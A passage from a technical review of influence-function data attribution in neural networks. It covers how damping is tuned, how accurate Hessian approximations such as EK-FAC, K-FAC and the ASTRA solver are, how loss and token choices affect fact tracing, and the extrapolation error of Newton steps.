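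Damping resembles shrinkage, a technique statisticians use when they estimate a covariance matrix from limited data. The estimate's largest eigenvalues tend to be too large and its smallest too small, so they pull it towards a simpler matrix. *Fast Deep Hedging with Second-Order Optimization* interprets damping as shrinkage. The paper is about training, but the same reasoning applies to influence scores because their curvature matrices also come from limited samples.

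Some damping would be appropriate even with a perfect curvature estimate, because the retrained models in an LDS test stop after a finite number of steps, which acts like damping.

### What tuning for the LDS selects

Choosing λ by LDS selects the penalised problem whose solution best predicts the results of retraining on random subsets, averaged over a set of queries. This is a reasonable goal for a general-purpose method but may be wrong for a specific use.

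The λ that best predicts the effect of removing random subsets may be too large or too small for more systematic removals. At a minimum of the training loss, the variance of a random subset's average gradient along each eigenvector is proportional to the eigenvalue. Removing all the documents from one publisher, or all the examples with a certain labelling error, can push the parameters in quite different directions. The size of the random subsets seems to matter less. In the sensitivity study, the LDS followed a similar curve over λ whether the subsets contained 25%, 50% or 75% of the data.

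Finding mislabelled examples may work better with much more damping. As λ grows, the ranking by self-influence approaches a ranking by gradient length, which found mislabelled digits very well in Schioppa and colleagues' tests. On GPT-2 small, however, ignoring curvature sharply reduced the LDS. These results come from different models, but they suggest that the best λ for finding label errors can be very different from the best λ for the LDS. Someone searching for label errors can tune λ more directly by deliberately corrupting some labels and training one model on the result, instead of retraining hundreds of models.

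The diffusion study tuned λ for TRAK and D-TRAK on the LDS, then used the same values in a different test, which removed the 2% or 10% of images with the highest scores and retrained the generator. The images EK-FAC identified were more influential than those either method identified. Tuning λ for that test might have narrowed the gap. Using the same retrained models to choose λ and to report the LDS also makes the LDS higher than it would be on new data. The diffusion study partly addresses this by also reporting results for default λ values.

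A λ that works well on average over queries can also be a poor choice for one of them. If most queries in the running example resembled (10, 1, 0.1), the selection rule would set λ to about 2. For the query (1, 1, 1), the scores would then be 0.098 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.050 for C. C would rank last, but it ranks first at λ = 0.01, the value the rule would choose for this query alone.

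## Does a more accurate inverse give better attributions?

For a fixed curvature matrix and damping constant, solvers differ only in how closely they approximate the same IHVP. In controlled tests, a closer approximation usually gives scores that better predict the results of retraining, though the size of the improvement depends on the network. For some tasks, such as finding the document from which a language model learned a fact, other choices can matter more than the accuracy of the inverse.

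### The solver or the formula?

In 2020, Basu and colleagues compared influence scores with the results of retraining for networks of very different sizes, and the two often didn't match. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the two for the test image with the highest loss, computed over its 40 highest-scoring training examples. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small photographs.

| Network | MNIST, with weight decay | MNIST, without | CIFAR-10, with weight decay | CIFAR-10, without |
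|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, the correlation fell steadily on both datasets as the networks got deeper. Without it, the correlation did not fall steadily, and two of the networks had a higher correlation on CIFAR-10 than they did with weight decay. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images.

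Poor attributions could come from the solver or from the influence function itself. Experiments on Iris, where the networks were small enough to invert the Hessian exactly, point mostly to the influence function. For a network with one hidden layer, the exact inverse gave a correlation of 0.97 with weight decay but only 0.51 without it. The Hessian was singular in the second case, so the researchers added a damping constant of 0.001, but the solver still introduced no error. The predicted parameter changes also differed greatly in size from the real ones. LiSSA did only marginally worse than the exact inverse on these networks.

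The larger experiments can't settle the question, because the retraining runs they used as a reference were too noisy. When Basu and colleagues trained the ImageNet model for two more epochs (passes over the data) without deleting anything, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.68. Deleting a single image would probably have a much smaller effect, so even perfect scores might have correlated poorly with the retraining results. A fair test of the inverse would need a reference averaged over many runs.

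### Adding one approximation at a time

Hong ran such a test on networks small enough that the whole Hessian could be computed, using 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. For each setting, Hong drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained 50 networks on each half. The LDS measured how well influence scores predicted the average result of the 50 networks trained on each half.

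The experiment compared five matrices: the Hessian, the Gauss-Newton matrix G, G without the interactions between layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC. Each matrix after the Hessian adds one approximation to the one before it, so comparing the two shows the effect of that approximation.

To measure the error of an approximate inverse, Hong applied it to a training gradient v and multiplied the result by the exact Hessian. A perfect inverse would return v. The error is the squared length of the difference between the final vector and v, divided by the squared length of v. This ratio is averaged over training gradients.

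Lower error went with a higher LDS. The Hessian did about as well as G or better, followed by G without interactions between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. Each cell in the table gives a step's share of the total increase in error between the Hessian and K-FAC, then its share of the total drop in LDS.

| Approximation added | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5%, 71.6% | 2.6%, 19.4% | 0.04%, 5.2% |
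| Ignore interactions between layers | 6.7%, 13.1% | 12.6%, 26.3% | 8.3%, 47.0% |
| Switch to EK-FAC | 29.6%, −2.3% | 26.8%, 30.4% | 50.7%, 8.7% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2%, 17.6% | 58.1%, 24.0% | 41.0%, 39.2% |

After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with G added only 3.5% of the error but accounted for 72% of the LDS loss. After 1,000 epochs, it accounted for 5% of the LDS loss. This drop fits the theory, because the part of the Hessian that G leaves out shrinks as a network fits its training labels. These percentages are shares of a total that also changes during training. The five methods' LDS values were closer together near convergence, so a more accurate matrix improved LDS less there.

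In the abstract, Hong attributes most of the error and most of the lost attribution quality to K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues. The claim about error holds in most settings. However, the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC never accounts for more than 46% of the drop in LDS in the experiments on training length, depth and width, so the claim about attribution quality does not fit the reported figures.

Error and LDS can diverge partly because underestimating a curvature produces a much larger error than overestimating it by the same factor. If a method makes a curvature ten times too small, that component of v becomes ten times too large, and its relative squared error is 81. If the method makes the curvature ten times too large, the component shrinks to a tenth of its correct size, and the error is only 0.81. Yet shrinking a score to a tenth can change a ranking as much as inflating it tenfold.

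Depth mattered more than width. Ignoring interactions between layers caused 9% of the LDS loss in networks with one hidden layer and about a quarter in networks with four or eight. Deeper networks also had larger errors and a lower LDS whichever matrix Hong used.

The 10-epoch figures come from networks of depth eight, and Hong warns that uncertainty is considerable both for deep networks and early in training. To avoid biasing the comparison, Hong used no damping, but instead used a pseudo-inverse that discarded every eigenvalue with an absolute value below 0.0001. The five matrices have different eigenvalues, so this cut-off removes different directions from each, which may explain some of the differences in LDS. With ordinary damping, the flattest directions would have less weight and the gaps between methods might be narrower. Hong did not test other cut-offs, convolutional networks or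 transformers.

### ASTRA: starting from EK-FAC and correcting it

EK-FAC is fast, but its answer doesn't improve with more computation. LiSSA's does, but very slowly along flat directions. ASTRA, from Wang and colleagues, uses EK-FAC as a preconditioner for LiSSA. Its update is

x ← x − α(P + λI)⁻¹[(G̃ + λI)x − q],

where x is the current estimate of the IHVP, q is the query gradient, α is the step size, P is EK-FAC's approximation of G, and G̃ is the Gauss-Newton matrix of a random batch.

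The bracketed expression is the same one LiSSA uses. Its average over batches is zero only at the exact solution, (G + λI)⁻¹q, so errors in P change how quickly the solver reaches this solution, but not the solution itself.

If x starts at zero, the expression in brackets is −q. One step with α = 1 then gives x = (P + λI)⁻¹q, which is the EK-FAC solution. Each later step corrects this solution using actual Hessian-vector products. Wang and colleagues skip the first step by starting from the EK-FAC solution.

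To see why this is faster, suppose P has the right eigenvectors but estimates a curvature of σ as p. Each step multiplies the error along that direction by

1 − α(σ + λ)/(p + λ).

With plain LiSSA, the factor is 1 − α(σ + λ), which is very close to 1 along flat directions. Dividing by p + λ removes most of the difference between flat and sharp directions if the estimates are roughly right.

EK-FAC is exact in the running example and leaves nothing to correct, so the table uses K-FAC's less accurate curvature estimates as the preconditioner. These are 37, 3.7 and 0.37, while the true values are 100, 1 and 0.01. The step size α is 0.37 because K-FAC underestimates the first curvature, and a step size of 1 would make that component diverge. There is no damping or batch noise.

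| Steps | A's score | B's score | C's score | C's score with plain LiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 6.44 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 9.94 | 0.49 |
| Exact | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The three scores start out equal, and one step puts them in the right order. With a preconditioner that is wrong by a factor of 37 along the flattest direction, C's score comes within 1% of its exact value after about 460 steps, 100 times fewer than the roughly 46,000 that plain LiSSA needs.

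On real networks, ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. A step size of 0.01 worked in all four settings for which Wang and colleagues plotted the solver's progress, whereas LiSSA needed different step sizes for different networks. The solve may not have been exact, however. With the plain update above, 200 steps of size 0.01 leave about 13% of the initial error where EK-FAC estimates the damped curvature correctly, and about 82% where its estimate is ten times too large. The scores may therefore have stopped improving noticeably before the solver corrected EK-FAC's worst overestimates.

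### How much ASTRA improves the LDS

Wang and colleagues compared ASTRA with EK-FAC in seven settings: two regression datasets, MNIST, two versions of a clothing-image dataset, a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. One version of the clothing data had random labels on 30% of its images, and its network trained for only three epochs. They obtained the reference results by retraining models on 100 random halves of the data, with several runs per half. For GPT-2, this took 1,000 fine-tuning runs.

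ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost every setting. Both methods used the same damping λ, calculated from the length and learning rate of the training run, so the gain comes from a more accurate inverse rather than a better choice of damping. This is the most direct evidence that solver accuracy matters for real networks.

The improvement was especially large for the ResNet-9, where the LDS was 0.6 for ASTRA and 0.25 for EK-FAC. Wang and colleagues say that the ASTRA scores were averaged over several separately trained models but don't say this about the EK-FAC scores, so averaging may account for part of the gain. A large improvement is plausible for this network because EK-FAC makes extra assumptions about convolutional layers that ASTRA's Hessian-vector products don't require.

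Averaging over models also helped ASTRA more than it helped EK-FAC. Averaging removes much of the variation in scores between models trained from different random starting points, but it can't remove errors that EK-FAC makes in the same way on every model. With an accurate inverse, a larger share of the remaining error is random, so averaging removes more of it.

Using the same λ for both methods isolates the effect of accuracy, but it may put EK-FAC at a disadvantage. EK-FAC's small eigenvalues are its least reliable, and a larger λ would reduce their effect, so tuning λ separately for each method might narrow the gap between the two. The gap between ASTRA and plain LiSSA also depends on λ. It was larger in the experiment on removing flat directions, where Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.0001.

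The extra accuracy takes a few hundred Hessian-vector products per query, each on one batch. For a single query, this adds little to the time needed to compute the gradient of every training example. With thousands of queries, the added time matters more, because the queries can share the training gradients but each needs its own solve.

### When the gradient dot product does as well

LiSSA has sometimes done worse than the gradient dot product, possibly because of poor solver settings. But the dot product can also compete with a method that estimates curvature well if other parts of the score change.

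Yu and colleagues showed this with their benchmark of invented facts. In one task, a language model learns that a made-up function always returns the same value. In the other, it learns arbitrary sorting rules, such as sending luggage with a red strap to a queue called Birch. If N documents teach a fact, a method's recall is the fraction of them that it ranks in its top N.

Yu and colleagues changed two parts of the score that don't involve the inverse. One was the loss used for the training gradients. They replaced cross-entropy with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the token's predicted probability. This removes the factor of 1 − p that cross-entropy puts on each token's gradient. For example, if the model predicts the token that states the fact with probability 0.99 and an irrelevant token with probability 0.5, cross-entropy multiplies the first token's gradient by 0.01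 and the second's by 0.5, giving the irrelevant token 50 times the weight.

Yu and colleagues also changed how they combined token scores into a document score. The usual method averages over every token, but most tokens have nothing to do with the fact. They averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document.

The table shows recall averaged over different numbers of documents per fact. "Decoys" are short added documents that imitate the query's wording but describe a different function. BM25 is a standard search method based only on shared words.

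| Task | Dot product, standard | EK-FAC, standard | Dot product, both changes | EK-FAC, both changes | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 0.07 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Functions with decoys | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Sorting rules | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The gradient dot product with both changes did better than EK-FAC without them on all three tasks. The two changes together raised the average recall of six gradient-based methods by 35 to 72 percentage points, and the dot product gained the most.

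The two changes worked best together. In one model trained with decoys, the dot product's recall was 0.01 with neither change, 0.30 with the ten highest tokens alone, 0.35 with log-odds alone and 1.00 with both. The choice between averaging and adding token scores also had a large effect. With log-odds and every token included, the dot product's recall on the task with decoys was 0.05 with averaging and 0.85 with adding. Averaging strongly favours the decoys because they have about 12 tokens each, while real documents have more than 200.

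With both changes, curvature still helped on the hard sorting-rules task, where EK-FAC had a recall of 0.55, compared with 0.31 for the dot product. Curvature also helped when the loss stayed as cross-entropy. Selecting each document's top tokens raised EK-FAC's recall to 0.89 on the functions and 0.87 with decoys, while no other method exceeded 0.22 on either task. This may be because EK-FAC's inverse partly cancels the factor of 1 − p. Confidently predicted tokens contribute almost nothing to the empirical Fisher, so dividing by its small eigenvalues increases their weight again.

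BM25 achieves near-perfect recall in these tasks using only shared words. Yu and colleagues also ran a retraining test on FTRACE-TREX, an existing fact-tracing dataset. They removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model eight times and measured how much its factual accuracy fell. A larger fall means the method found more influential documents. The table gives the results for the largest number of removals.

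| Method | Standard score | Both changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 7% | 23% |
| EK-FAC | 30% | 46% |

In this test, using curvature helped more than changing the loss and token selection. Switching from the dot product to EK-FAC added 23 percentage points and the other changes added 16, and each gain was the same with or without the other. Which improvement looks more important therefore depends on the test.

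Log-odds helped in a retraining test, which is surprising because the influence formula uses the gradient of the training loss, and the model trained on cross-entropy. The timing of learning may explain the improvement. By the end of training, the model predicts a learned fact confidently, so the cross-entropy gradient of a document containing that fact is close to zero, even if the document had a large effect earlier. Log-odds partly restores the document's influence score. A more accurate inverse at the final weights would not, because the small gradient is correct for those weights.

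The benchmark also included no inverse more accurate than EK-FAC, and it used EK-FAC with almost no damping. Its results show that the loss and the token selection can matter a lot, but not how much ASTRA would improve attributions once both are chosen correctly.

### What an exact inverse would still miss

Even a perfect inverse leaves an error, because an influence score is a linear extrapolation. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, calculate how large this error is for convex losses. They compare influence functions with a single Newton step. If a set T of training examples is removed, the two estimates of the new parameters are

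influence function: θ\* + H⁻¹ Σ gᵢ

Newton step: θ\* + H_T⁻¹ Σ gᵢ.

Both sums run over the removed examples. The influence function uses H, the Hessian of the loss summed over all the examples, while the Newton step uses H_T, the Hessian of the loss summed over only the examples that remain.

In the example of ten numbers, the influence function predicted a mean of 4.1 instead of 4.0 because it divided by the summed Hessian of all ten numbers, which is 10. A Newton step divides by the Hessian of the remaining nine, which is 9, and gives the correct mean, 5 − 9/9 = 4.0. A Newton step is exact for any quadratic loss, but the influence function can be wrong even if the solver inverts H exactly.

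For other losses, both estimates have errors. Rubinstein and Hopkins derive their size for logistic regression with d parameters and n training examples whose features follow a normal distribution. When k random examples are removed, the distances between the estimates grow as follows, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

- From the Newton step to the retrained parameters: kd/n².
- From the influence function to the Newton step: √(kd)·(k + d)/n².

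In this model, removing k random examples typically moves the parameters by about √(kd)/n. Dividing each method's error by that distance gives a relative error of about √(kd)/n for the Newton step and (k + d)/n for the influence function. With a million examples, 100 parameters and one removal, these are roughly 0.001% and 0.01%. The Newton step is about ten times more accurate, but both errors are so small that an approximate solver could easily introduce a larger one. The extrapolation error matters more when the number of parameters or removed examples is not small compared with n.

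The advantage of the Newton step also depends on which examples are removed. For the set of k examples that makes the error largest, both distances grow roughly as k²/n² once k is larger than d, so the Newton step no longer has a clear advantage.

Newton steps are rarely practical for large models, because each removed set needs a new inverse. Rubinstein and Hopkins analyse two approximations that still add up one score per example. Rescaled influence functions compute a Newton step for each removed example separately and add the results. For logistic regression, this divides each example's usual contribution by 1 − h, where h is the share of the curvature along the example's gradient that comes from that example alone. In the example of ten numbers, h is 1/10, so dividing the predicted shift of 0.9 by 1 − h = 0.9 gives the correct shift of 1.

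Doubly rescaled influence functions also multiply the total by n/(n − k), because removing k examples reduces the curvature of the whole dataset. When half the data is removed, this factor doubles the predicted effect. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested both versions on artificial data and on film reviews, using logistic regression on features from a fixed language model. The doubly rescaled version and the Newton step were much more accurate than the other two methods, especially for large removals.

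An LDS test would miss much of this improvement. Its subsets are all the same size, so multiplying every prediction by n/(n − k) doesn't change the order of the predictions. The correction for each example can change the order, but only if h differs noticeably between examples.

These error rates apply only when d and k are both much smaller than √n, and most deep networks are far outside that range. Rubinstein and Hopkins also prove a more general result that doesn't require the whole loss to be convex. If the loss on the remaining examples curves upwards in every direction near the Newton step, and its curvature changes slowly enough along the way, a local minimum lies close by, but retraining a deep network wouldn't necessarily find it. If a network has more parameters than its data can determine, its loss has no curvature in some directions, so it doesn't meet the condition unless the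 loss includes a penalty such as weight decay.
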